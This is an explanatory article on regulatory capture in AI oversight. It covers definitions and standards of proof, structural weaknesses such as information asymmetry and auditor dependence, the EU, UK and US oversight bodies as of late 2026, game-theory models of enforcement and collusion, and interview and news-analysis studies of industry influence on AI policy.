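# Structural weaknesses that expose AI oversight to regulatory capture

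## Regulatory capture and the bodies that oversee AI

Regulatory capture happens when regulation shifts from serving the public interest to serving the industry it governs. Scholars began studying it in the 1950s, starting with the US commission that oversaw the railways, and later applied the idea to broadcasting, aviation and banking. The economist George Stigler gave the best-known account of it in a 1971 essay. He argued that a few firms with a lot at stake in a rule will spend money and attention on shaping it, while millions of consumers who each have little at stake will not. He concluded that industries generally acquire regulation and run it for their own benefit.

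Governments have only begun to oversee the companies that build general-purpose AI models (developers), especially the few that build the most capable ones (frontier developers). They do so largely through small, new bodies that rely on these companies for technical knowledge, access to the models and sometimes the tests. The conditions that worry scholars of regulatory capture are therefore already present and can be examined before any harm is done, although they do not show that anyone has captured AI oversight.

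### A two-part test

*How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) examines industry influence in the United States, drawing on expert interviews. It defines regulatory capture as a policy outcome that goes against the public interest and results from industry influence on policymakers. This is narrower than everyday usage, in which "capture" can mean anything from bribery to a rule that somebody dislikes. The outcome may be the content of a rule, the way an agency enforces it, or the design and funding of the agency itself.

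Suppose an agency drops a plan to make developers test whether their models can help people make biological weapons. This is regulatory capture only if the test would have served the public and the developers' influence led the agency to drop it. If the agency dropped the plan because its own staff misread the evidence, that is an honest policy failure. If developers lobbied against a test that really was useless, they influenced the agency without harming the public.

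Industry participation is therefore not wrong in itself. Wei and colleagues call some of it inevitable and desirable, because companies can give regulators expertise and insight into the industry, both of which matter a great deal in AI. An ordinary example is DualChem, a standardised test of 600 chemistry questions that the company Scale AI released in October 2026. Scale built it under a research agreement with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government body that tests AI models by agreement with developers. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026), the government chose the subject and Scale supplied expertise in building tests. Scale's head of policy said that policy decisions had to stay with the government. CAISI gained a test whose questions were not in the models' training data, built by a company that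 sells testing services to both government and industry. The government now depends a little more on industry, but nothing in the arrangement amounts to a policy outcome against the public interest.

Capture also differs from corruption. An official who takes a bribe knowingly breaks the law, whereas capture can happen among honest people. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) lists frequent channels of capture as gaps in expertise, the power to set the agenda, and the revolving door, the movement of staff between regulators, auditors and the firms they oversee. Wei and colleagues leave bribes out of their discussion of the United States, but their 15 mechanisms of influence include several forms of "cultural capture", in which officials lean towards the views of people they identify with, know socially or look up to. Officials influenced this way may sincerely believe they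 are serving the public.

### Rules that keep rivals out, and rules that are too weak

Stigler worried about regulation that protects the firms already in a market. An established company may welcome an expensive licence if the expense keeps newcomers away. The standard example is the US Civil Aeronautics Board, a now defunct agency that controlled which airlines could enter the market. In 1975 a Justice Department official calling for a change in the board's statute told a Senate subcommittee that regulatory agencies had generally used their discretion to favour the firms they were supposed to regulate.

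Influence can also weaken rules, which Carpenter and Moss call corrosive capture in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014). In one of their examples, two federal banking agencies ruled in the 1990s and early 2000s that state mortgage laws did not apply to lenders under federal supervision. They consider capture a plausible explanation but do not claim to have proved it.

Both fears turn up in debates about AI, often among people who want opposite things. A critic who has entry barriers in mind looks at a proposal to license advanced models and sees frontier developers shutting out start-ups. A critic who has corrosion in mind looks at the absence of a licence and sees the same companies escaping control. Wei and colleagues observe that most commentators on AI governance mean only the entry-barrier kind when they say "capture". They also question the sincerity of some of the talk, since companies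 have made the accusation where it seemed to serve their own interests. (The experts whom they interviewed worried mostly about rules that were missing, weak or lopsided.)

Carpenter and Moss give a reason to expect more pressure for weak rules than for barriers to entry, at least where influence works through shared assumptions and vocabulary. Lower regulatory costs can benefit a whole industry, so its firms can easily agree on a message, whereas a barrier to entry helps some firms at the expense of others. This reasoning applies only partly to AI, because there are few enough frontier developers that they could agree on a barrier.

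### What a claim of capture has to establish

Carpenter and Moss wrote after the financial crisis of 2007–2009 and the Gulf of Mexico oil spill of 2010, when commentators on the left and the right were finding captured agencies everywhere, mostly on thin evidence. They ask anyone who alleges capture to supply:

- a benchmark, that is, an account of the public interest definite enough for someone to show that it is wrong;
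- a shift in policy away from that benchmark and towards the industry's interest;
- deliberate action by the industry, effective enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of the shift.

Many claims of capture offer no evidence on the last point. Showing that a firm had a motive is not enough, because nearly every regulated firm has one, and showing that it profited is not enough either. Stigler proposed inferring a law's purpose from its effects by looking at who gained. The economist Roger Noll replied that all regulation redistributes income, so a search for winners is almost certain to find some.

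The most quoted document in the field also proves little. In an 1892 letter, the lawyer Richard Olney advised a railroad president not to seek repeal of the law that created the Interstate Commerce Commission, because he expected the commission to come around to the railroads' view as it aged. Scholars have cited the letter ever since as evidence that the railroads captured the commission. Carpenter and Moss point out that it records only what one observer with a stake in the matter expected. They rate the airline case as the closest to a full demonstration of capture in the United States, but even that case lacks firm proof that the airlines' actions caused the shift.

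This is a high bar, and Carpenter and Moss accept that it may lead them to miss real cases. The requirement to show intent fits AI especially poorly, because a developer may tell a regulator in good faith that a test is impractical and be wrong. If a bad rule follows, Wei and colleagues' definition covers it, but Carpenter and Moss's does not, because they require that the industry knowingly push policy away from the public interest. The wider definition suits AI, where so much influence takes the form of expert advice. Anyone alleging capture must still identify a benchmark for the public interest, show that policy shifted away from it, and show that industry influence caused the shift.

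Choosing a benchmark for capture is also difficult because people disagree about what AI regulation is for, a question Wei and colleagues decline to settle. AI has so few earlier rules that nobody can measure a shift against past policy. Policy must instead be compared with a statute's aims, an earlier draft, or an explicit argument about what the public needs.

Capture also comes in degrees. Carpenter and Moss call capture strong when influence does so much damage that the public would be better off with no regulation, or with a new policy and a new agency. Under weak capture, the industry's influence reduces the benefit of regulation but still leaves the public better off than no regulation would. They suspect that weak capture is fairly common. If they are right, evidence of industry influence on an AI regulator would usually be a reason to repair the regulator, since abolishing it would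 leave the public worse off.

### Information asymmetry and four structural weaknesses

A structural weakness is a feature of an oversight arrangement that makes capture more likely whatever the intentions of the people in it. Such weaknesses are visible beforehand, while proof of capture tends to come late, if at all. One way to recognise them is to imagine replacing every official and executive with someone more scrupulous. The problems that would remain are structural, because they lie in who holds the information, who pays whom, or who writes the first draft.

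The most general weakness is information asymmetry, the gap between what a developer knows about its models and what a regulator can find out. Every industry has such a gap, but governments have narrowed it in some. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) contrasts AI with cars. The US road safety agency runs vehicles carrying test dummies into walls, shares the data with the public and sets national standards. An agency can buy a car, but it can see an unreleased model, or the record of what went wrong in a developer's internal tests, only if the developer shares them or a law compels it to.

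Wei and colleagues write that a company with an information advantage over its regulator can release information selectively, withhold it, mislead officials, or swamp them with material that all points the same way. Even a developer that does none of this decides much of what the regulator sees first. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), which draws on a 2025 paper by Thomas Metcalf, argues that information asymmetry, rapid innovation and concentrated resources all amplify the tendency to capture, and gives AI tools as a prime example. This is a theoretical expectation and does not measure how often capture happens.

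In AI oversight, the asymmetry first appears as dependence on companies for expertise and access. CAISI can test an unreleased model only if the developer agrees, and in the case of DualChem it also turned to a company for the test itself. An agency that depends on firms in this way has a reason to avoid quarrels with them, even if none threatens to withdraw.

A second weakness is that industry leads much of the work on technical standards and makes many of its safety promises through voluntary frameworks, which carry no legal duty or penalty. Whoever writes a standard decides much of what "safe enough" means before any regulator applies it. Outsiders may also be unable to read a voluntary framework's terms. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported in September 2026 that the White House had finalised a voluntary framework for testing frontier models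 the month before but had not published it.

Developers also choose and pay many of their auditors, the outside bodies that check a developer's models, safeguards or claims. An auditor that hopes for the next contract has a reason to be lenient with the client, whether or not it acts on it. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) states that safety claims about AI rest entirely on companies' own evaluations or on assessors that the companies select, but "entirely" is too strong because government bodies in the United States and Britain also test models.

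Finally, small agencies face a few very large firms. CAISI has $10 million a year, which ABC News puts at about an eighth of the budget of its British counterpart. Concentration is a separate problem, because when a handful of companies build all the most capable models, a regulator that loses the goodwill of one of them loses information about a large part of the industry. Wei and colleagues count an underfunded agency among the possible outcomes of capture, so a small budget could invite capture or be a sign that it has already happened. Distinguishing the two would require evidence about who kept the budget small.

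All of these arrangements have sensible reasons behind them. Many of the engineers who understand frontier models work for the developers, and a standards committee without those engineers would write poor standards. Somebody has to pay auditors, and new agencies start small. An oversight system could have every one of these weaknesses and still produce good rules.

### Who oversees AI in December 2026

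Under the European Union's general AI statute, the AI Act, the European Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose AI models, and national authorities supervise most other systems. Member states had until August 2025 to set up those authorities, but many have been slow to do so. In the summer of 2026, the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* listed only five countries with a fully notified contact point (Cyprus, Ireland, Italy, Latvia and Lithuania) and three more whose national decisions were still pending.

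The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law, has been in force since July 2026. It delays many of the duties for high-risk systems and expands the AI Office's enforcement role, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). The AI Office now has sole charge of AI systems built on a general-purpose model from the same corporate group, and also supervises AI within the largest online platforms. The timetable below combines dates from the Future of Privacy Forum and from *digital omnibus on artificial intelligence* by the Slovenian regulator AKOS.

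| Date | What takes effect |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2026 | The AI Act in general, apart from the postponed parts |
| 2 December 2026 | A ban on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or non-consensual intimate material; transparency duties for generators of synthetic content that were on the market before August 2026 |
| 2 August 2027 | Duties for general-purpose models that were on the market before August 2025; the deadline for national regulatory sandboxes (supervised testing with some relief from penalties) |
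| 2 December 2027 | Duties for high-risk systems in fields such as employment, education and law enforcement, originally due in August 2026 |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk systems that are regulated products or their safety components, originally due in August 2027 |

The postponement is a good test case for the standard of proof. The industry gains because companies avoid the cost of the high-risk duties for a year or more. But the Future of Privacy Forum attributes the delay partly to missing guidance and late harmonised standards, the European technical standards that products can follow to be legally presumed compliant. The Commission presented the Omnibus as a way to cut administrative burdens. To call the delay capture, a critic would have to show that it harmed the public on balance and that companies' influence helped cause it.

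In the United Kingdom the AI Security Institute, a government research body, tests frontier models and studies their risks.

The United States has no federal statute that places general safety duties on frontier developers. By October 2026, CAISI, part of the Commerce Department, had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). "Super intelligence" is the president's preferred term for AI. In November, ABC News reported that the center had no permanent head and had stopped publishing its research. Former officials also said that the White House had asked the center's leaders to report informally to a White House office. Political control of an agency is a different problem from capture unless industry is behind that control. Some critics fear that it is, while others expect the closer tie to the White House to bring the center more prominence and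 perhaps more money.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the Accord) exists alongside CAISI as a set of voluntary commitments that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed on 29 September 2026. The companies have since agreed, among other things, to hire external auditors by 31 December, though Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. The companies settled the dates with the Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force. The task force adopted its charter on 15 October, which started a 120-day period for working out how the government should handle AI, according to Gold (2026) in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*. It also commissioned a report on AI risks from the president's science advisers.

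The administration can act more forcefully when it wants to. *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) describes how the Commerce Department used export controls in June 2026 to make Anthropic suspend access to its newest models, then lifted the restriction within weeks after informal negotiations.

State laws have gone further. Under SB 53 in California and the RAISE Act in New York, the largest frontier developers have to make their safety frameworks public and notify the state when a serious safety incident occurs. Ramzanali and Lenhart add that an Illinois law will soon require frontier developers to hire independent auditors, and that California will soon begin designating and overseeing organisations that verify AI risks.

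## Game theory: when regulators stop punishing

A regulator that works closely with companies may get better results than one that treats them all as suspects, but it may also stop enforcing the rules. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, helps predict which will happen. Scholz (1984), in *Cooperation, Deterrence, and the Ecology of Regulatory Enforcement*, built the model that later work on capture extended.

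### The enforcement game

A firm either complies with the purpose of a rule or evades it. At the same time, an agency chooses whether to enforce flexibly, overlooking technical violations, or strictly, insisting on the letter of every rule. In Scholz's air pollution example, the agency's payoff is the tons of pollution removed each year, and the firm's is its annual cost.

| | Agency is flexible | Agency is strict |
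|---|---|---|
| Firm complies | 100 tons; firm pays $2 million | 125 tons; firm pays $4 million |
| Firm evades | 50 tons; firm pays $1 million | 75 tons; firm pays $3 million |

Two of these outcomes are rough estimates from real cases in California. In one district, a firm changed its production process with the agency's tacit consent. The change cut emissions more than the legally required scrubber would have, and it cost less. In another, a long legal battle ended with the firm installing the smallest scrubber the law allowed and running it at minimal efficiency. Scholz invented the figures for a firm that exploits a flexible agency and for an agency that demands the scrubber even after the firm has changed its process.

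Whatever the agency does, the firm saves $1 million by evading. Whatever the firm does, the agency removes 25 more tons by being strict. If they meet only once and each follows its own interest, the result is 75 tons at a cost of $3 million, although both would prefer 100 tons at $2 million. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma and label its payoffs with four letters:

- T (temptation) is what a player gets by exploiting a cooperative opponent;
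- R (reward) is what each gets when both cooperate;
- P (punishment) is what each gets when neither does;
- S (sucker) is what a player gets by cooperating with an opponent who does not.

The dilemma requires T > R > P > S, and also 2R > T + S, so that steady cooperation beats taking turns at exploiting each other. T is the firm's payoff from evading while the agency is flexible, and the agency's payoff from being strict with a firm that has complied.

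### Tit-for-tat

Cooperation becomes possible when the agency and the firm expect to meet again. Under a strategy called tit-for-tat, the agency starts flexible and then copies the firm's last move, so it becomes strict if the firm evades the rules and flexible again once the firm complies.

Suppose the firm values a payoff in the next round at a fraction w of the same payoff now. This discount factor reflects both how much less future money is worth to the firm and how likely the firm thinks another round is. Against a tit-for-tat agency, a firm that always complies gets R every time, worth R/(1 − w) in total. A firm that always evades gets T once and P from then on, worth T + wP/(1 − w). Complying is worth more when

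w > (T − R)/(T − P).

A firm could also alternate between evading and complying. It would then get T, S, T, S and so on, worth (T + wS)/(1 − w²). Steady compliance beats this when

w > (T − R)/(R − S).

The political scientist Robert Axelrod, whose work Scholz built on, had shown that if neither of these strategies does better than cooperating with a tit-for-tat player, no other strategy does. In the pollution example, both fractions equal 0.5. Scholz took 20% as a typical cost of capital for an industrial corporation and converted it to a discount factor of 0.8, which is above both fractions, so most firms should comply. A firm close to bankruptcy cares little about later rounds and should evade.

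All of this depends on the agency punishing evasion. Scholz cites an estimate by Chester Bowles, based on his experience at the US wartime price-control office. Bowles thought about 20% of firms would obey any rule and 5% would never obey. The other 75% would probably obey, but only if the threat to punish the worst 5% was convincing.

The agency must also find out what the firm did. Scholz models slow detection as longer rounds of the game. If w is 0.8 for one year, it falls to 0.64 when detection takes two years and to 0.41 when it takes four, which is too low for cooperation in his example. Information asymmetry can therefore undermine cooperation even without lobbying. A developer that expects a shortcut to stay hidden for years has little reason to fear the agency's eventual response.

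CAISI has a more basic problem. Because it depends on developers' consent, it has no strict option of its own and cannot play tit-for-tat. (The Commerce Department does have one, in its export controls.)

### An agency that takes the firm's side

Scholz briefly considers capture by supposing that being flexible wins the agency political support that it values as much as removing another 26 tons of pollution. When the firm complies, flexibility is then worth 126 to the agency and strict enforcement 125. When the firm evades, the values are 76 and 75. The agency is always flexible because that is the better choice whatever the firm does, so the firm always evades.

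Ayres and Braithwaite treated capture as a matter of degree in *Tripartism* (1991) and repeated the algebra in their book *Responsive Regulation* (1992). In their model, lobbying changes what the agency cares about. The agency puts a weight α on the firm's payoff and 1 − α on its own original payoff, so at α = 1 it cares only about the firm's interests. Bribes, friendships and well-prepared submissions can all raise α.

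The algebra is simplest if the firm and the agency have the same four payoffs, measured in money. When both cooperate or neither does, they receive equal amounts, so α makes no difference to R or P. When the agency is strict with a compliant firm, the agency gets T and the firm gets S. A captured agency values this outcome at

(1 − α)T + αS = T − α(T − S).

This falls below R, and the agency loses its temptation to be harsh, once

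α > (T − R)/(T − S).

When the agency is flexible with an evading firm, the agency gets S and the firm gets T. A captured agency values this at S + α(T − S). This rises above P, and the agency loses its will to punish, once

α > (P − S)/(T − S).

The outcome depends on which threshold is lower. The table shows what an agency with α = 0.3 would do under two sets of payoffs.

| | T=5, R=4, P=2, S=0 | T=5, R=3, P=1, S=0 |
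|---|---|---|
| Harshness towards a compliant firm ends above | α = 0.2 | α = 0.4 |
| Punishment of an evading firm ends above | α = 0.4 | α = 0.2 |
| Towards a compliant firm, at α = 0.3 | Flexible (4 beats 3.5) | Strict (3.5 beats 3) |
| Towards an evading firm, at α = 0.3 | Strict (2 beats 1.5) | Flexible (1.5 beats 1) |
| The firm's best choice, at α = 0.3 | Comply (4 beats 2) | Evade (5 beats 0) |

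With R = 4 and P = 2, mild capture helps both sides. The agency is flexible with a firm that complies and strict with one that evades, so a firm that moves first chooses to comply even if the two never meet again. Each side gets 4, instead of the 2 it would get from mutual hostility. If further lobbying pushes α above 0.4, the agency stops punishing. The firm then evades and gets 5, while the public interest the agency was meant to protect gets 0.

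With R = 3 and P = 1, the first effect of capture is to make the agency unwilling to punish evasion. At α = 0.3 the agency is strict with firms that comply and lenient with firms that evade, which is the worst possible combination. Above 0.4 it is lenient with everyone, and the firm still evades. No amount of capture helps in a single encounter. A little capture can help when encounters are repeated, because at α = 0.1 the agency still punishes evaders and the discount factor it needs to sustain cooperation falls from 0.67 to 0.6.

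Mild capture can help in a single encounter if the agency gains less by being harsh on a compliant firm (T − R) than it loses by letting an evader go (P − S). In Scholz's pollution example, both amounts are 25 tons. If 25 tons are worth $1 million, the thresholds for ending harshness and punishment are both one third, so any influence strong enough to end the harshness also ends the punishment.

### Efficient and harmful capture

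Ayres and Braithwaite conclude that some capture is desirable because the agency's original payoff leaves out the losses of the firm, which is also part of society. With T = 5, R = 4 and S = 0, an agency that turns harsh on a compliant firm gains 1 and lowers the firm's payoff by 4. An agency that weighed both sides equally (α = 0.5) would never do this. The condition 2R > T + S guarantees it, because the value of α at which the agency stops being harsh is then below one half.

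Ayres and Braithwaite call a move from mutual hostility to mutual cooperation "efficient capture". "Inefficient capture" is a move from cooperation to unpunished evasion, which lowers total welfare. "Zero-sum capture" is a move from hostility to unpunished evasion, where the firm gains and the public loses. Total welfare can rise or fall in this case. It rises from 4 to 5 in the first set of payoffs, but Ayres and Braithwaite expect the public to lose more than the firm gains in cases such as pollution. Zero-sum capture is also unfair because it gives cheats an advantage over firms that obey the law.

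Efficient capture benefits the public, so it does not count as regulatory capture under the definition that Wei and colleagues use. "Reasonableness" would be a more natural name for it. But the same lobbying can produce both efficient capture and regulatory capture, and the firm has no reason to stop at the point that suits the public. With the first set of payoffs, a firm facing a hostile agency gains 2 by raising α just above 0.2 and another 1 by raising it above 0.4, so it will keep lobbying if the extra lobbying costs less than 1.

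Ayres and Braithwaite hope that lobbying an agency to be fair is cheaper than lobbying it to ignore cheating. They want regulators to develop a professional culture that disapproves of both harassment and leniency. Their main safeguard is a third player, a public-interest group with powers of its own. John Braithwaite still expects those with money to capture regulation if there is no such group.

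Efficient capture helps only when an agency would otherwise be harsh on firms that comply. *Tripartism* concedes that many agencies probably have no temptation to do this. Sympathy for industry would do little at such an agency except weaken its will to punish. Ayres and Braithwaite also regard failure to punish as the more common problem. A third of the 96 Australian regulators in a 1986 study by Peter Grabosky and Braithwaite had not prosecuted anyone in three years. The argument for efficient capture in AI is therefore weak unless somebody shows that regulators are being harsh on developers who comply.

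### The same conditions favour cooperation and capture

Grabosky and Braithwaite found that agencies were more likely to avoid prosecution and cooperate when they oversaw few companies, dealt with a single industry, sent the same inspectors back to the same companies, and recruited many inspectors from the industry. Ayres and Braithwaite point out that tit-for-tat and capture explain these findings equally well. Regular contact makes future dealings more likely, which supports tit-for-tat. It also gives officials time to adopt the industry's outlook, and both sides time to learn whether they can trust each other with an improper bargain.

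This creates a dilemma for anyone designing an agency. Rotating inspectors makes capture harder, but an inspector who will never return has less to offer a firm in exchange for good behaviour. Narrow rules leave officials less room for favours but also rule out sensible bargains like the changed production process in California. Making one agency responsible for many industries weakens each industry's influence, but its staff know less about each one.

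Frontier AI is an extreme case because there are so few companies to oversee. Scholz cites 1,515 inspection sites per inspector for the US workplace safety agency, which had a reputation for strictness, and 63 for California's more cooperative dairy inspectorate. A body that oversees a handful of frontier developers can build long relationships even more easily than the dairy inspectors, and is more exposed to capture for the same reason. Regulators who run regulatory sandboxes are also more exposed, because sandboxes are designed around repeated cooperation.

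A small number of firms can also bargain together. In Scholz's example, an agency would rather have 80 tons removed peacefully than 75 after a legal battle. If all the firms jointly offer 80, the agency may accept, even though it could have got 100 by dealing with them separately. Scholz thinks this is most likely when an isolated agency regulates a single industry of well-organised firms, provided the industry as a whole does not benefit from the regulation. A single frontier developer can still abandon the joint offer, and a tit-for-tat agency gives it a reason to.

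### When an agency can hide what it knows

In the enforcement game, the agency alone decides how to treat the firm, but many agencies report to a legislature that knows less than they do. Laffont and Tirole's *The Politics of Government Decision-Making* (working paper 1988, journal article 1991) modelled capture as a bargain to withhold information from the legislature.

The firm in the model is a monopoly, such as a utility, whose technology is either cheap or expensive to run. The firm knows which, but the legislature does not. An agency investigates and sometimes finds proof of which it is, which it can withhold but cannot forge. The legislature then sets the firm's output and payment based on the agency's report and the firm's observable costs.

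If the legislature learns that the technology is cheap, it pays no more than necessary. If it remains ignorant, the firm can pretend that the technology is expensive and claim payment for cost-cutting work that it never had to do. Let e be the effort that the legislature expects from a firm with expensive technology, Δ the head start that cheap technology provides, and ψ(e) the cost of making an effort e. The firm's gain from keeping its secret is

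ψ(e) − ψ(e − Δ).

For example, if ψ(e) = e²/2, Δ = 2 and e = 6, the gain is 18 − 8 = 10. The firm would give up to 10 to have the agency report that it found nothing.

However, favours cost the firm more than they are worth to the official. Bribes carry legal risk, and an official may value hospitality at less than it costs. Laffont and Tirole assume that the firm must spend 1 + λ dollars to give the agency a benefit worth one dollar, so the agency can get at most the firm's gain divided by 1 + λ for its silence. To keep the agency honest, the legislature must offer at least that much as a reward for producing the proof. With λ = 1 and a secret worth 10 to the firm, the reward must be at least 5, and this minimum doubles if the value of the secret doubles.

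Rewards cost public money, so the legislature also has reason to make the secret less valuable, which it can do by expecting less cost-cutting when the agency finds nothing. If e falls from 6 to 4 in the example, the secret is worth 8 − 2 = 6, and a reward of 3 is enough. The contract moves closer to "cost-plus", under which the government reimburses whatever the firm spends. This reduces what a firm with cheap technology can gain by pretending its technology is expensive, but it also gives a firm with expensive technology less reason to cut costs.

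The legislature can also make less depend on the agency's report, or refuse to buy from any firm with expensive technology. If it refuses, a firm gains nothing by pretending its technology is expensive, but the public loses the service when the technology really is expensive. Ethics laws and limits on later employment instead raise λ. They also have a drawback, since expertise is scarce and some of it moves through the revolving door.

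If the legislature gets all this right, no bribe is paid. Laffont and Tirole compare visible collusion to the tip of an iceberg, and the rules meant to prevent it to the larger part below the surface. A search for improper deals could find none even though the threat of capture had made regulation much less efficient. The firm can also lose from its ability to influence the agency, because the legislature responds by reducing what the firm can earn.

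All of this assumes a legislature that wants to serve the public. Such a legislature only loses by restricting its own choices. Without that assumption, it may make sense to limit what public officials can do. In *The Politics of Government Decision Making*, a companion paper on regulatory institutions, Laffont and Tirole (1989) argue that limits on a regulator's tools or scope affect its incentive to side with interest groups.

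In AI the valuable secret is more likely to be a bad test result than a cheap technology, but the bargain would be similar. Suppose, for illustration, that disclosing a result would delay a release and cost the developer $100 million, and that the developer must spend $5 to give officials $1 of benefit. The reward for honesty would then have to be $20 million, twice CAISI's annual budget. Bonuses for officials are therefore a poor defence, and it makes more sense to reduce the value of silence. If release were forbidden until there was positive evidence of safety, a report that the agency found nothing would no longer help the developer. The drawback is that some safe models would have to wait.

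Laffont and Tirole also find that interest groups have more power when they benefit from the legislature's ignorance, because the agency in their model can do favours only by hiding information. Consumers who want cheap and plentiful output don't benefit from this secrecy, because output is higher when the legislature is well informed. Environmentalists may benefit if pollution rises with output, since the legislature's ignorance keeps output low. By the same logic, an AI agency could do a favour for a developer that wants a danger kept quiet, but not for a campaign group that wants it disclosed.

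### How large is α?

These models direct attention to how soon a regulator discovers evasion, whether it can punish, how much the firm gains from leniency, and how cheaply the firm can do officials favours. Some of the results also hold without assuming equal payoffs. *Tripartism* gives a general formula in which a higher α always reduces both the temptation to be harsh and the will to punish.

The same formula shows that a developer that controls what an agency knows about a danger needs far less sympathy from its officials, so information can substitute for lobbying. Suppose leniency is worth 3 to a developer that evades a rule, and the evasion harms the public by 27. An agency that knows this will punish unless α exceeds 27/(27 + 3), or 0.9. If the agency believes the harm is only 1, it stops punishing once α exceeds 1/(1 + 3), or 0.25.

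These equations don't give the value of α for a real agency. The payoffs in the worked examples are invented, and even Scholz's two real cases supplied only rough estimates. Some evidence supports his broader claim about cooperation. Ayres and Braithwaite describe his 1991 study of workplace safety enforcement in 34 US states, which found enforcement more effective where officials concentrated firm action on the worst employers. That finding supports combining flexibility with punishment, but it does not measure capture.

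An agency's behaviour is also hard to interpret. When an agency is flexible and firms comply, it may be playing patient tit-for-tat or may be mildly sympathetic to the industry, and Ayres and Braithwaite say they do not know which is more common. An agency that leaves evaders alone may be captured, may have failed to notice the evasion, or may have lacked the money for a court case. To estimate α, researchers would need cases in which an agency knew of an evasion, had the power to act and did nothing, and a record of how much harm its officials thought the evasion would do.

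## Interviews and news analyses of industry influence

Most information about industry influence on AI policy is private, so it is hard to observe how far officials favour developers. Researchers have instead interviewed people who work on AI policy and searched news reports for signs of influence.

### Seventeen interviews

Wei and colleagues held 17 interviews in January and February 2024, one of them with a group. Two were with congressional staffers, one current and one former, five with academics and other researchers, six with people at American think tanks, an advocacy group and a foundation, and four with people at think tanks in the EU and Britain. They found interviewees through lists of AI policy experts, web searches and referrals, and did not approach anyone then working for a company that develops general-purpose models.

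Each interview began with questions about what AI regulation should achieve and what companies wanted from it. The experts then saw a table of ways in which an industry can influence policy and said which mattered most in AI. The final table lists 15 mechanisms. Companies can lobby officials or obstruct procedures. They can offer donations and gifts, make private threats, or hire through the revolving door. They can set the agenda, manage what officials learn, or overload them with information. Three forms of cultural capture work through shared identity, social ties and status. Companies can also influence policy through academics, private regulators (such as auditors and standards bodies), public relations and the media.

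Wei and colleagues report that agenda-setting came up as an important channel in 15 of the 17 interviews, advocacy in 13, academic capture in 10, information management in nine, and status and media capture in seven each. Only four experts considered donations and gifts important at the time, and none thought companies were using private threats.

Agenda-setting means steering what officials discuss. Experts described companies telling policymakers that regulation would make the United States lose its race with China, or shifting the debate to technical details, where companies have the most expertise. Academic capture often starts when university researchers need computing power that companies own. As an example of information management, interviewees said that OpenAI had disclosed little about GPT-4 compared with its earlier models.

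Most of the experts interviewed feared that industry influence would produce weak regulation or none. Their examples included exemptions for particular companies, duties placed on businesses that use a model instead of on its developer, and self-regulation in place of law. Only three discussed companies using AI policy to affect competition, and two of those were doubtful. One said developers had not yet commercialised their products successfully enough to be seeking protection from competitors. The other thought regulatory barriers to entry were irrelevant when training a model costs a billion dollars. Most interviewees did not believe industry had already captured US policy on general-purpose AI.

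These counts show how many experts considered a channel important, not how often companies used it or whether it worked. The table made the answers easier to compare but may have prompted some of them. Excluding developers' staff avoided self-serving answers, but those staff know best what companies asked for and why. Many interviewees work for organisations that compete with companies for officials' attention, which gives them a reason to notice corporate influence and perhaps to overrate it.

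The interviews also contain little about enforcement, the subject of the game-theory models, because no government in the United States, Britain or the EU was yet enforcing rules on general-purpose AI. The experts did not agree on a benchmark for the public interest. They named 14 different goals for regulation, although preventing harm came up in 15 interviews.

### One hundred news articles

In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) drew up a longer list of 27 mechanisms from earlier research, news reports and discussions among experts.

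| Category | Mechanisms | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Direct influence on policy | 4 | Lobbying, private meetings, political contributions |
| Conflicting involvement | 3 | Revolving door, officials who own shares in companies they oversee |
| Market influence | 4 | Setting standards in closed consortia, recruiting small firms to oppose a policy |
| Elusion of law | 6 | Disregarding laws, misinterpreting them, retaliating against whistleblowers |
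| Epistemic and discourse influence | 10 | Funding research, hyping technology, playing down risks |

Birhane and colleagues then looked for these mechanisms in two sets of articles. They used the first set, 25 articles drawn at random from a pool of 100, to test the list. Seven experts had collected the pool over ten months, deliberately choosing articles about regulation and the narratives around it.

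The second set contained 75 Reuters articles from three periods between October 2023 and March 2025. These covered the final negotiations on the EU's AI Act and the international AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France. A Google News search produced 24,629 results. Birhane and colleagues kept only Reuters, which had the best reliability rating in an earlier analysis of news sites, and narrowed the results by title to 181 articles before drawing the sample.

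Two members of the team read each article separately. They chose exactly the same mechanisms for 21 articles, at least one in common for 44, and none in common for 35. They then discussed every disagreement and dropped any label they could not agree on. For example, one reader had labelled an article about a partnership between the French developer Mistral and a German defence start-up as economic coercion of a government. The team removed the label after deciding that coercion required an explicit threat.

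The final count was 249 instances, 79 in the first set and 170 in the second. The two most frequent categories were epistemic and discourse influence, and elusion of law. Birhane and colleagues also recorded the arguments people in the articles made against regulation, and found them in 49 of the 100. The most common were that regulation stifles innovation (16 articles), is red tape (15), threatens the national interest, and harms competitiveness (12).

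Lobbying appeared in 40% of the experts' articles but only 3% of the Reuters articles, and the revolving door appeared in 24% and 5% respectively. A news agency can easily report a lawsuit or a speech, but it seldom learns what lobbyists say in private. Copyright and privacy disputes may therefore rank high partly because they happen in public, and the low Reuters figure for lobbying is very weak evidence of how much lobbying took place.

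Many of the 249 instances would also fail the two-part test for capture. A company that breaks a privacy law has evaded regulation but has not necessarily influenced anyone who makes or enforces the rules. When an official repeats an industry argument, the readers could label this as a government adopting industry framing, even if the official simply finds the argument convincing.

The study also has no comparison group. Sixty-four of the 75 Reuters articles contained at least one mechanism, but nobody can tell whether that is a lot without applying the same method to other news, such as coverage of drug regulation. The team did not code attempts by campaign groups to influence the same policies. The average rose from about two mechanisms per article in the first two periods to about three in early 2025, which could mean that companies were exerting more influence or that Reuters was covering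 different stories.

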